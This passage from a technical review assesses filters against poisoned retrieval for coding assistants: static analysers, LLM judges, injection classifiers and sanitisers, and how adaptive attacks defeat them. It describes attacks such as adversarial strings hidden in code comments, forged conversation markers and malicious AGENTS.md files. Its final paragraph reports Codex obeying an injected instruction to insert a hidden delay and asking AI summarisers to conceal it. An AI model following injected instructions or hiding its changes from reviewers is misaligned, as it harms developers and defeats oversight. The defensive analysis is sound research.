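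When the surrounding code was insecure, the share of attempts that compiled and withstood the attack fell for all five models, by between 25 and 49 percentage points, with an average of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. In one task, it read a neighbouring file that handled a similar job, and its new code checked the length of its data only when that file did.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Asked separately why they had written it that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of warning the user unprompted, at 11.8%, and three of the five models never did so. Telling an agent to follow the project's style, which is an ordinary request from a developer,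 widened the gap between the secure and insecure versions to between 39 and 55 points.

In a second experiment, the agents wrote 96 small web applications from scratch in a folder that already held unrelated applications. When the existing applications had kinds of flaws that could also occur in the new one, the share of correct and secure results was an average of 3.4 percentage points lower than with no existing applications. Kinds of flaws that couldn't occur in the new application had no consistent effect.

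This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the others. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, gave six models either the vulnerable or the fixed version of a C or C++ function, using 200 such pairs, and then asked for a new function. On average, 48.7% of the new functions were vulnerable after a vulnerable example and 45.4% after a fixed one. The difference was not statistically significant for any model, and the researchers concluded that modern models resist picking up flaws from a single example.

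But Wu and colleagues' main prompt asked for a function that solved a different problem in a different domain, so the example was of little use for the task. GPT-4o's rate rose by only one point in their test, compared with 16 points in the test by Lin and colleagues, where the example often was the requested function. The mismatch may not fully explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues got similar results when they told models to imitate the example's patterns exactly. But that prompt didn't give the model a specific task that the example obviously solved either. Retrieval systems are meant to find examples that fit the task, so the reassuring result covers the less important case.

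It is not known whether the original rates of 48% and 93% hold for the frontier models of 2026. Sun and colleagues studied code already in the developer's repository, not documents fetched from outside, and they did not test deliberate poisoning. They also chose tasks for which similar code existed, and in the bad version most of that code was insecure, which is a stronger influence than one bad document among several. Their results do show that models still copy the code they are given, even though they have become much better at programming.

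### The most a filter could achieve

A filter can remove only the harm that retrieval adds. Suppose that its recall is *r* and that the system replaces each vulnerable example it catches with a safe one. The expected vulnerability rate is then:

```
V(r) = V_clean + (1 - r) × (V_poisoned - V_clean)
```

For CodeLlama in the study by Lin and colleagues, V_clean is 29% and V_poisoned is 48%. A perfect filter would bring the rate back to 29%, not to zero. With 80% recall, the result would be 29 + 0.2 × 19, or about 33%. The same sum for other cases gives:

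| Experiment | Poisoned | Filter with 80% recall | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, CodeLlama, one document, known request | 48% | 33% | 29% |
| Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o, one document, known request | 42% | 29% | 26% |
| Lin and colleagues, CodeLlama, 20% added, unknown requests | 36% | 30% | 29% |
| Gadey and colleagues, CodeLlama | 93% | 42% | 29% |

The filter helps most against documents that someone has carefully matched to a request. In the third row, even a perfect filter could gain only seven points. Some of the remaining 29% is probably due to the judge sometimes flagging safe code, but most of it has to be handled in other ways, such as checking the finished program.

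The table's figures also apply only if every request is at risk, as it was in these experiments. If only one request in a hundred had a matching poisoned document, a perfect filter would lower CodeLlama's overall rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Filtering could still be well worth doing for such a small reduction, because an attacker who plants a flaw knows where to look for it.

The formula also assumes that a safe and equally relevant replacement exists. Lin and colleagues had one for every function because they started from pairs of vulnerable and safe versions. A real system may find nothing comparable, which leaves the model with less retrieved code to work from. In the web-application test by Sun and colleagues, secure retrieved examples raised the share of correct and secure results by an average of 4.4 percentage points compared with no examples, so a good replacement seems better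 than none. Replacement is harder still when the insecure code is in the developer's own repository, where the agent may need to read it to do its job.

The formula also leaves out the harm done by removing safe documents by mistake. The gap between Jina and BM25 gives some idea of that harm. The similarity of CodeLlama's output to the reference code was 0.77 with one retriever but 0.17 with the other, which usually failed to supply the right function.

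Finally, the calculation assumes that a filter is equally likely to miss any vulnerable example, which is probably wrong. A filter will tend to catch the obvious flaws, and a capable model might have corrected those anyway. If so, the documents the filter misses are the most likely to do harm, and 80% recall would prevent less than 80% of the added flaws.

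## Can a filter tell that a retrieved snippet is insecure?

A filter can sometimes tell that a retrieved snippet is insecure. In recent tests, static analysers caught anywhere from about 5% to 94% of insecure programs, and where they caught 94%, they also flagged most of the secure ones. LLM judges have done better, but in one large test the researchers told the judge which mistake to look for. A filter reading an unfamiliar snippet wouldn't have that hint.

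A filter could use a static analyser, an LLM judge or a classifier trained on vulnerable and fixed code. The two log-download functions that Gadey and colleagues published show how each one works and where it gets stuck. These are the lines that matter, slightly shortened:

```java
// safe
String path = folder.getAbsolutePath() + File.separator + securityCheck(filename);
FileInputStream fis = new FileInputStream(path);

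// unsafe
String path = folder.getAbsolutePath() + File.separator + filename.trim();
FileInputStream fis = new FileInputStream(path);
```

`trim()`, which only strips spaces, is a standard Java function. `securityCheck` belongs to the project, and its code is somewhere outside the snippet.

### Static analysers

The simplest analysers look for patterns. They parse the code into a tree of function calls, arguments and other parts, then compare each part with a list of rules. A match produces an alert that gives the line, the rule and usually a CWE number. Bandit does this for Python. Semgrep does much the same for many languages, with rules that resemble the code they match.

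Pattern matching doesn't work well on the log functions. A broad rule that flags every file path containing a variable matches both versions. A narrow rule against `trim()` in a file path separates them, but it would miss the same flaw in code that uses `filename` untrimmed. Both versions open the file with the same line, and whether that line is safe depends on what the code did to the file name earlier.

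Data-flow analysis tracks the file name through the code. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, stores a program in a database and searches it for routes from a source to a sink. In the unsafe version, the route starts at `filename`. CodeQL has a description of the Java library in which `trim()` returns nearly the same text, so it treats the result as untrusted, even after the code adds a folder name in front. The text then reaches `FileInputStream`, which opens the file, and CodeQL reports path traversal.

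In the safe version, the name passes through `securityCheck`. If the analyser has that function's code, it can follow the name through it and may recognise the check. Otherwise it needs a default rule for unknown functions. If the rule is that they pass untrusted data along, the analyser raises a false alarm on the safe version. If the rule is that they make data safe, it correctly clears the safe version but would also clear code whose function checks nothing.

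This is much less of a problem when the check is a well-known library function. Morkonda, Selim and Assal ran CodeQL on Python code that seven assistants had written from the same prompts (*Security of LLM-generated Code*, 2026). One prompt asked for a web address that opens an image by name. CodeQL flagged Gemini's version, which put the name straight into the file path, but not the version from IBM's watsonx, which used `send_from_directory`, a library function that only serves files from a given folder.

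But CodeQL found no instances of six other weaknesses that Morkonda and colleagues were looking for, and it had no query for three of them. Some flaws are hard to express as a route from source to sink, especially when something is missing, such as a login check before a sensitive operation.

### How much static analysers miss

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) report the widest range of results in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. They had three open-weight models write Python programs for three benchmarks and compared the alerts from Semgrep and Bandit with each benchmark's own measure of security. All the code was newly generated, so the study did not test retrieved snippets.

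On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test. The analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those insecure programs. Many of the flaws have no distinctive pattern for a rule to match.

The RiskyPy benchmark strongly favors Bandit and Semgrep, because it includes a task only if one of them had flagged a model's solution to it. The tools still missed between 6% and 20% of the insecure programs. They also flagged so many secure programs that an alert was only weak evidence of insecure code. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 45.5% of all working programs were insecure, compared with 47.6% of flagged programs.

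The third benchmark, BaxBench, tests running web applications by attacking them. DeepSeek's flagged applications were slightly less likely to be exploitable than its applications overall. The most common alert was for a network setting that the task required.

Lunghi and colleagues also gave the models the analyser's alerts while the models were writing code, and asked them to put the task first if it conflicted with an alert. The models still removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the applications unreachable. With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, however, the same method raised the share of programs that were both secure and functional from 52.5% to 64.4%. A filter that attaches analyser alerts to retrieved snippets might have similarly mixed effects.

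The 5% figure doesn't apply directly to poisoned documents. Recall should be higher for the flaws that Gadey and colleagues planted, because most of them follow a classic route from source to sink, which analysers are designed to find. But most retrieved snippets are incomplete, unlike the generated programs, and that could lower recall.

Other studies put recall somewhere in the middle. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two analysers with human verdicts on 1,080 code samples from GPT-4o, of which 39% were vulnerable. Semgrep caught 54% of the vulnerable samples and CodeQL caught 34%. Together they caught about 58%, little more than Semgrep alone, because they mostly caught the same ones. Requiring an alert from both would have caught only 30%, but those shared alerts were right more often (76% of the time,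 compared with 52% for Semgrep alone).

The test most similar to scanning a knowledge base used training data. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) used short, separate Python snippets, each with a description of its task. Improta poisoned the collection by replacing some snippets with insecure code that did the same job, leaving the descriptions unchanged. With 60 poisoned samples among 1,200, Semgrep caught 35 of the poisoned samples and also flagged 80 clean ones. If those rates held for the knowledge base in *CodePoisonRAG*, where 0.7% of the documents were poisoned, only about one alert in 18 would be correct.

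### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads code as text, so it can assess code that doesn't compile and look for flaws that no rule describes. Its verdict depends heavily on the question in the prompt, and "Is this code secure?" doesn't specify what to look for or how strict to be.

Gadey and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each of their ten types of weakness. The judge had to name the source, the sink and each step that carried data between them, and could answer "vulnerable" only if it found all of these. The instructions also told it not to accept superficial safeguards, such as deleting the dots from a file path.

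For the unsafe log function, such a judge should name the request parameter as the source, `trim()` as the step in between and `FileInputStream` as the sink, and answer "vulnerable". The safe version calls `securityCheck`, whose code the judge can't see. Its instructions are to answer "safe" if a link is missing or vague, so it should clear this version, but largely because of the function's name. The same instructions include the example of a function called `isValidUrl` that always returns "true" and so protects nothing. A judge can only detect that if it has the function's code. A filter could therefore fetch the missing function where possible, and allow "can't tell" as an answer where it isn't.

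*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* gives the best figures for a judge's accuracy. Lin and colleagues ran their judge on their full collection of real functions, each in a vulnerable and a fixed version. It caught 72% of the vulnerable functions in C, 76% in C++ and Java, and 80% in Python. Its recall was similar, at 75% to 79%, on generated code that two of the researchers checked by hand.

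This judge had a large advantage, though, because it was told which mistake to look for. A language model had already read the patch that fixed the original flaw, along with the flaw's public description, and summarised the mistake and its remedy. A filter has no patch for an unfamiliar snippet, and if it had one, it could use the fixed code instead. Without the summary, the model behind the judge, DeepSeek-V2.5, would probably have had a recall lower than the reported 72% to 80%. Today's models are much better at reading code and might do as well without the summary, but these figures don't show whether they would.

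Without a hint, a filter has to check for every weakness that might be present, and each check can raise a false alarm. If ten checks each wrongly flag 2% of harmless snippets and their mistakes are independent, together they flag about 18%. The developer's request can shorten the list, since a function that only reads a log file is unlikely to contain SQL injection. Morkonda and colleagues instead used one GPT-4o prompt to check for all six weaknesses that CodeQL didn't find, and told the model to report only those it was highly confident about. That should reduce false alarms but miss more flaws.

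The choice of model also matters. In the tests by Gadey and colleagues, the two judges that disagreed about Qwen's programs used the same rules. The smaller one, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, flagged all 85 programs. The researchers preferred GLM-5.1 because it was the stronger model, but they had no human verdicts to show which judge was right about the 17 disputed programs. A judge that flags everything catches all the insecure code, but it is useless as a filter because it also blocks all the safe code.

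Human reviewers can't always settle whether code is secure either. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced software engineers to label the same 50 programs as secure or insecure. The engineers agreed on only 33 (66%), with one calling 30 programs secure and the other 17. An LLM judge agreed with each engineer slightly more often than that (74% and 72%).

By contrast, the reviewers in Firouzi and Ghafari's study agreed almost completely. Their task was easier because they checked each sample for one named weakness and ignored any others. This is a good reason to give an LLM judge specific questions too. It also means that filter builders must decide what counts as insecure before a recall figure means much.

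### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples instead of following written rules. Its developers collect functions with known flaws, along with the fixed versions, and label each one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts these labels from the code with fewer errors. The trained model can then score new code, and the filter flags anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws but produces more false alarms.

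The classifier would give each log function a score without an explanation. The two versions share nearly all their text, so their scores will be close unless the classifier was trained to detect the one call that differs. Training on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code helps, because the fix is often the only difference between them. But the classifier might also learn that words like "security" and "check" tend to appear in fixed code, and it would then get this pair right because of those words instead of the call.

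A small classifier can score very well at detecting insecure code. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that labelled 95.5% of a public vulnerability dataset correctly and is small enough to run on every retrieved document with little compute. CodeQL labelled 50.2% correctly, which is no better than guessing if half the code is vulnerable. The classifier also beat the static analysis tools by a wide margin on 142 human-labelled Python samples.

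A single accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors divide between missed flaws and false alarms. Trained classifiers also generally do best on code like their training examples, and a knowledge base may contain old C code, half-finished forum answers and languages that the training data barely covered. I would want to see results on such material before relying on the 95.5% figure.

Some detectors need no labels and instead rely on poisoned samples standing out from the rest in a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Improta tested two such methods, and both did badly. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, their best F1 score, which combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40, compared with 0.70 for Semgrep. In one set-up, the detector labelled 61% of an entirely clean collection as poisoned. The methods probably did badly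 because the insecure snippets did the same jobs as the secure ones and contained no odd words or symbols, so little made them stand out.

The table compares the detectors whose published figures are enough to calculate both error rates. The last column is calculated from the reported totals, recall and precision.

| Detector and study | Code | Vulnerable code flagged | Secure code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
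| Semgrep and Bandit, Lunghi and colleagues | SecEvalPlus | 4–6% | 2–8% |
| Semgrep and Bandit, Lunghi and colleagues | BaxBench, DeepSeek only | 32% | 36% |
| Semgrep and Bandit, Lunghi and colleagues | RiskyPy | 80–94% | 70–86% |
| CodeQL, Firouzi and Ghafari | GPT-4o samples | 34% | 11% |
| Semgrep, Firouzi and Ghafari | GPT-4o samples | 54% | 32% |
| Semgrep, Improta | Short snippets, 5% poisoned | 58% | 7% |
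| LLM judge with hints, Lin and colleagues | Real functions, vulnerable and fixed | 72–80% | 12–19% |

A useful detector has a much higher number in the third column than in the fourth. The judge has the widest gap, even though it had to distinguish between versions of the same function that might differ by a single line. Semgrep, tested on Improta's short snippets, has the second widest. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the studies use different code and different definitions of "vulnerable".

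### When the safety check is somewhere else

Retrieved code is often a fragment, which some tools can't process. Lin and colleagues used an LLM judge partly because standalone functions are hard to compile, which rules out analysers that have to build the program first. Improta chose Semgrep because it reads the source text directly. It therefore doesn't need the code to compile, but the rest of the program is still missing from the analysis.

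Consider a function that a search might return on its own:

```python
def read_log(name):
    with open("/var/log/app/" + name) as f:
        return f.read()
```

If the program passes `read_log` whatever a visitor typed, the function allows path traversal. If the calling code first checks the name against a fixed list of log files, the function is harmless. The snippet is identical in both cases, so no detector can tell them apart from the snippet alone. The log-download functions have the reverse problem, because the missing code is the function they call rather than the code that calls them.

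When a snippet comes from a repository, a filter can often find the surrounding code it needs. If grep returns one line, the filter can open the file, read the whole function, and look for its callers. A system that indexes files in chunks can run the analyser on each whole file beforehand and store the result with each chunk. Neither method works for a forum answer, because there is no code beyond the fragment to analyse.

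The developer's request can partly stand in for the missing caller, because the snippet's safety depends on how the new program will use `read_log`, not on how the original author used it. If the request is for a web endpoint, the filter should assume that visitors supply the name. An LLM judge can take the request into account if it is simply added to the prompt, but a static analyser would need someone to turn the request into a list of sources, which is much harder to automate.

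### Does it help to remove comments?

In tests by Gadey and colleagues, comments that made false claims about a poisoned document's safety raised the number of flawed programs CodeLlama wrote only from 77 to 79. Removing comments is easy and seems a sensible defense against such claims, but it may therefore help little.

The whole difference came from SQL injection, where seven out of ten programs were flawed without the false comments and nine out of ten with them. That increase could easily be due to chance. For the other nine types of weakness, the totals were the same with and without the comments.

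Comments could affect the detector more than the model that writes the code. A false claim in a comment doesn't affect a static analyser that checks only the code, but it could mislead an LLM judge, which reads the comments too. Gadey and colleagues didn't measure whether their comments would have misled a judge screening the documents. One cautious design would remove comments from the judge's copy only, so that the judge has to rely on the code while the assistant still gets the explanations, which are often the reason a page is worth retrieving. But the judge would then miss honest comments, such as "the caller must check this name first", which are sometimes the only sign of a condition that the code doesn't show.

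### Filters in front of a code generator

No one seems to have published an experiment that puts one of these detectors between the retriever and the code generator and measures both the flaws it prevents and the useful code it removes. The accuracy figures come from tests on generated programs, training data and collections of known flaws.

Even defences designed for poisoned knowledge bases mostly don't screen the retrieved code. CodeGuarder, the framework in *Give LLMs a Security Course*, instead adds security knowledge to the prompt. When Gadey and colleagues tested their attack against it, 84 of the 85 poisoned documents still reached the model. The attack success rate fell from 93% to 71% with CodeLlama and from 80% to 40% with Qwen, which is a real improvement but still leaves many successful attacks for a filter to catch.

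The closest study to a direct test concerns stored memory. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, studied what happens when a developer tells an assistant to remember an insecure habit, such as using a weak hash function because it makes debugging easier. The assistant stores the preference and may apply it months later in an important program.

The researchers picked 29 tasks for ChatGPT and 28 for Gemini in which the assistant wrote vulnerable code only when it had an insecure preference in memory. They then added a filter that asked a language model, before storing each preference, which parts might lead to insecure code. The filter caught every insecure preference, taking 1.5 seconds per entry with GPT-4o and 2.9 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average vulnerability rate on these tasks dropped from about 53% to zero, as expected when the harmful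 entries never reach memory, and the code worked as often as before.

Asking the assistant to write secure code, without filtering, was less effective than filtering. Between 20% and 34% of the programs were still vulnerable, and ChatGPT's code passed its functional tests up to 16 percentage points less often. These results support removing bad material before the model reads it, at least when the filter can recognise it.

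But these preferences were much easier to recognise than a flawed snippet. Each was a single sentence that named the insecure practice and gave "ease of debugging" as the reason, so the filter did not have to trace data or account for missing functions. Chen and colleagues also do not report a false positive rate, and a filter that blocked every entry would have caught all the insecure ones too. A simple first check would have been to run the filter on the 15 harmless preferences from another part of the study, such as a preference for a particular style of variable name.

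## Can a filter detect text written to steer the assistant?

The best recent filters stop nearly all the prompt injections in some standard tests, but they miss many more when attackers adapt to them. Filtering is also harder for coding assistants than for most other uses, because the text that steers the model may not be an instruction, and much legitimate documentation consists of instructions.

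### Correct code with a harmful string beside it

A code scanner examines the code in a document, but that code may be correct while the text around it changes what the model writes. Zeng, Go and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants*, built an attack of this kind, called HACKODE. Each poisoned document gave a correct answer to a programming question, plus a short string that means nothing to a person. After reading it, the model often wrote a slightly different program, with a flaw the researchers had chosen. In one example, the document's code filled a block of memory correctly, but the model's version copied one value too many and wrote past the end of the block.

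The researchers took 35 recent Stack Overflow questions that models couldn't answer without outside help. For each question, they chose a flaw from one of five groups, including buffer overflows and faulty input checks. They tested four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters (internal numbers set during training). The attack succeeded in 84.29% of cases on average, with rates of 94.29% for CodeLlama, 85.71% for StarChat2, 80.00% for Mistral and 77.14% for Llama 2. Mistral and Llama 2 are general models, and some of their answers contained no code. The strings averaged 33 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) and made up only 3.44% of the model's input.

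Zeng and colleagues then tried the attack on ChatChat, a working application that looks up Stack Overflow answers. They served the poisoned answers from local pages so that nothing harmful went online. The attack succeeded 82.14% of the time with Mistral and 69.70% with CodeLlama, an average of 75.92%. These percentages match 23 out of 28 and 23 out of 33, the denominators being the number of strings that had worked on each model in the first test. Counted over all 35 questions, the rate would be about 66% for both models.

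These results don't show that HACKODE would work on today's leading assistants. The researchers needed a copy of each model, or of the model it was based on, and they didn't test closed models. The strings were also somewhat fragile, working in about 58% of trials when the researchers changed the wording of the request and the application's prompt.

The strings were in code comments. When the researchers put them in variable names instead, the attack's success rate with Mistral fell from 80% to 11%. Removing comments from retrieved code might therefore help a lot against this attack, although it would have done little against the false safety claims that Gadey and colleagues tested. A static analyser can find nothing until the model has written its program. Zeng and colleagues suggest running one at that point but warn about false alarms.

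### Cleaning up the characters

The defence that takes the least compute cleans a page's raw text by converting alternative forms of a character to a standard one and deleting zero-width characters, which a model reads but a person can't see. It can also remove text that the page hides from human readers, such as white text on a white background.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) adds rules for forged conversation markers. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show who is speaking. An attacker can put a fake marker in a document so that the text after it looks like a new request from the user. SPILLWAY replaces the forged turn with a placeholder.

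None of this requires a call to a model, so it takes very little compute. Its benefit is harder to measure because developers usually combine it with other defences, as SPILLWAY does with a control on the effects of the agent's actions. Instructions in plain English would still get through because they have no disguise to remove, and so would meaningless strings of ordinary characters.

Clean-up can also damage harmless pages. Documentation for people who build chat applications contains real conversation markers, and some languages, including Persian, need invisible characters to display words correctly. A sensible system would keep the original page and give the model the cleaned copy.

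### Looking for unusual text

Meaningless strings look odd, and a filter can measure that. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and perplexity summarises how badly it predicts a text:

```
perplexity = exp(-(1/N) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens))
```

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each one. The filter takes a document and returns this score after one pass through a small language model.

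A filter that averages perplexity over a long document can miss a short string. Suppose the average value of -log p is 2 for the ordinary text and 8 for the string. If the string makes up 3.44% of the document, it raises the perplexity only from 7.4 to 9.1. The string alone would have a perplexity of about 3,000, so the filter should score short stretches separately.

A perplexity filter can wrongly flag legitimate strings in code documentation that a model can't predict, such as file checksums, sample keys and compressed JavaScript. It is also likely to miss harmful text that reads well. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers several filters that use perplexity or similar signals, warn that poisoned text is increasingly fluent and similar to the rest of the knowledge base.

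Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, look for unusual meaning instead of unusual wording. Their filter computes an embedding for each retrieved passage and compares it with two reference collections:

```
score = a × (distance to the nearest harmless passage)
      - b × (distance to the nearest known attack)
```

The weights a and b set the importance of each part. A high score means the passage is unlike the harmless ones and close to a known attack. The filter also looks for telltale phrases, such as "system prompt", where they don't fit the topic.

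This filter is the first layer of a three-layer defence. The second layer puts markers around each retrieved document and tells the model to treat the contents as reference material, not as instructions. The third checks the finished answer for signs that an attack has worked and removes the suspicious parts or rejects the answer. Ramakrishnan and Balaji tested the layers on seven models with 847 attacks and 500 harmless passages.

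| Defence | Attack success rate | False positive rate | Task performance retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and markers | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| Filter, markers and answer check | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The 8.7% attack success rate depended on the last layer, which acts on the finished answer, as well as on filtering before generation. Without that layer, nearly a quarter of the attacks succeeded. The filter alone was least effective against the most sophisticated attacks, reducing their success rate by 42%, compared with 78% for the most basic ones.

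The false positive rate falls as the system gains layers, partly because the answer check can reverse a wrong flag. Most of the remaining false positives were passages with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation about system commands. A coding assistant reads a lot of such text, so the false positive rate could well be higher than 5.7% there. Even at 5.7%, the system would have a 44% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of ten harmless passages, if errors were independent.

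The filter added 23 milliseconds per retrieval and the answer check added 45 milliseconds per answer, together only about 2% of GPT-4's response time. But the 94.3% figure comes from tests of general knowledge, reasoning and question answering, not coding. The models also date from 2023, and the attacks were not adapted to the defence.

### Classifiers for prompt injection

A prompt-injection classifier takes a passage and returns the probability that it contains an injection. The system blocks the passage if the probability is above a threshold. Meta's PromptGuard 2 has only 86 million parameters, so running it on every document is fast and takes little compute.

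A classifier built to detect injected instructions can be very accurate on wording it recognises. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, tested PromptGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of about 1,000 cases in which a tool's output contains a harmful instruction. When each instruction came with a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, PromptGuard cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 38.6% to 0.1%. Without the phrase, the rate barely changed, from 34.4% to 33.8%.

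A more sensitive classifier can stop the agent from doing its job. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) tested one called Sentinel on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks such as managing email and booking travel. With Sentinel, no attack succeeded, but GPT-4o completed only 7% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 69% without the classifier. This was partly because a single flag on any tool output stopped the agent completely.

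### Removing the instructions and keeping the facts

A sanitising model deletes the suspicious text and passes on the rest. In a typical example, *CausalArmor* (2026) instructs its sanitiser to remove any commands, keep only the facts relevant to the user's request, and return the cleaned text without explanation.

Wang and colleagues built DataFilter, a model with 8 billion parameters, specifically to remove inserted instructions from outside documents. It takes the user's request and the document and writes a cleaned copy of the document. They trained it by inserting instructions from one example into the text of another and teaching it to return the original text.

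The table shows results from AgentDojo. The third column gives the success rate of the most effective of four fixed attacks against GPT-4o. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a language model kept revising the attacks to get past each defence. PromptArmor is another sanitiser, which uses a general model to find the injection and then deletes the matching text.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success, fixed attacks | Attack success, adapted attacks |
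|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 71.1% | 35.7% | 94% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% | 83% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds about 4% to both the time and the price of a task on GPT-5.1. That overhead is worthwhile against fixed attacks. But a model can introduce errors when it copies out a document. Early versions of DataFilter sometimes deleted an injection and then made up the rest of the text. The researchers trained the model not to do this, but even one wrong character can matter in a code sample.

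CommandSans uses a small model with 279 million parameters to label each token that is part of an instruction to an AI system, then deletes those tokens. It leaves instructions to people in place and can't add text of its own. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 34.67% to 3.48%, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as before.

CommandSans was much less useful for code. On the code questions in another benchmark, BIPIA, it lowered the attack success rate only from 35.5% to 33.0%. Das and colleagues examined the cleaned text and found that the filter had neutralised the malicious instructions but left the malicious code next to them. A coding assistant therefore needs a separate check on the code.

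Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, got better results on BIPIA's code task with a filter called SONAR. It takes in the user's request and a document, splits the document into sentences, and has a small model judge whether each sentence supports or contradicts the request. It combines two of these judgements into a score for each sentence:

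```
suspicion = z(contradiction) + z(-alignment)
```

Contradiction is the probability that the sentence contradicts the request. Alignment works in the reverse direction and is the probability that the request supports the sentence minus the probability that the request contradicts it. The function z expresses each value relative to the rest of the document, so a mildly odd sentence stands out in a dry manual. SONAR deletes the outliers, along with neighbouring sentences closely linked to them, and returns the rest. This took between 42 and 325 milliseconds on average, depending on the attack.

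SONAR's attack success rate on the code task was 15.0%, compared with 36.5% for the next best defence. But the model did what the user asked in only 44.7% of cases. SONAR also deletes at least one sentence from every document that has more than one, even if it finds nothing wrong. On general tasks without attacks, this lowered performance by an average of 4.3 percentage points. In an installation guide, the deleted sentence could be a step that the rest of the guide depends on.

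### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to score how likely the text is to contain an injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) discusses TaskTracker, which compares the numbers from before and after the model reads outside text to detect whether the model has drifted from its task. If it has, the system can stop before the model writes an answer.

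Probes add little computation because the model has to read the text anyway. *BASIS* (2026) gets all its scores from a single reading, without calling another model. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model normally doesn't have.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, examined a probe that, given one clean and one attacked input, would score the attacked one higher 99.8% of the time. They argue that this doesn't prove that the probe detects malicious content, because it may be responding partly to other differences between the clean and attacked inputs. Their evidence comes from one model and one benchmark of agents that operate a computer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

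Their labels also recorded only whether an injection was present, not whether it worked. BASIS tries to predict presence and success separately. The distinction would be useful for coding, where a security guide may quote an injection to explain it. An assistant can safely read the guide if the quotation doesn't change what the assistant does.

### When attackers adapt

Most of these figures come from fixed attacks, as do the classifier comparisons in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), but a real attacker who fails can try a different attack.

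In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers with plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, access to their scores. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors, including PromptGuard, and 71% against the fourth. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

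Sanitisers have the same weakness. The success rate of attacks against DataFilter rose from about 1% to 83%, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found notable failures in its own sanitiser only when the attacks adapted to it. Datta and colleagues report that adapted attacks succeeded at most 2.4% of the time against SONAR, but they designed those attacks themselves. I would wait for outside researchers to attack SONAR before relying on that number.

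Wang and colleagues call the adaptive test an unrealistic worst case because it assumes that the attacker knows the whole system. Someone who plants a web page may not know which filter will screen it or see the filter's score, but several of these filters, including DataFilter, are public, so an attacker can test against a copy. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that attacks became more successful as the model generating them became more capable. As models improve, a filter that did well last year may therefore do worse now, even if nobody has changed it.

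### Documentation made of instructions

An instruction to the assistant in an email or a bank statement is suspicious in itself, but a coding assistant often opens a page, such as an installation guide, to get instructions.

*VIGIL* (2026) applies a strict sanitiser to short descriptions of software tools. The sanitiser deletes content that uses words like "must" or "should", numbered steps, and sequences such as "first, then, finally", and it has to delete when in doubt. These rules make sense for tool descriptions, but a setup guide would lose most of its content, including security advice such as "you must check the file name before opening the file".

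A filter works better when it is given the user's request along with the document. Wang and colleagues first trained a version of DataFilter that received only the document. It stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. Given the request "set up this library", a filter can use it to justify keeping the installation commands. However, a malicious installation command fits that request equally well. Some of the attacks that got past the finished DataFilter looked like a necessary step in the user's task.

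CommandSans keeps instructions to people and removes instructions to AI systems, but this distinction is less useful when an agent follows a guide on a person's behalf. The altered guides in the Context Hub experiment, for example, required a package that didn't exist. A requirement like that could be addressed to a human developer, in which case CommandSans should keep it under its own rule.

Deleting every instruction to an AI system would also empty legitimate rules files, such as AGENTS.md. In 2026, NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* described how a dependency can exploit such files. The company's security testers made a malicious library, used it in a small Go program, and asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the task, the library wrote its own AGENTS.md file, with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the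 program and not to mention it. Codex added the delay, and in a comment it asked AI summarisers to leave the delay out of their descriptions.

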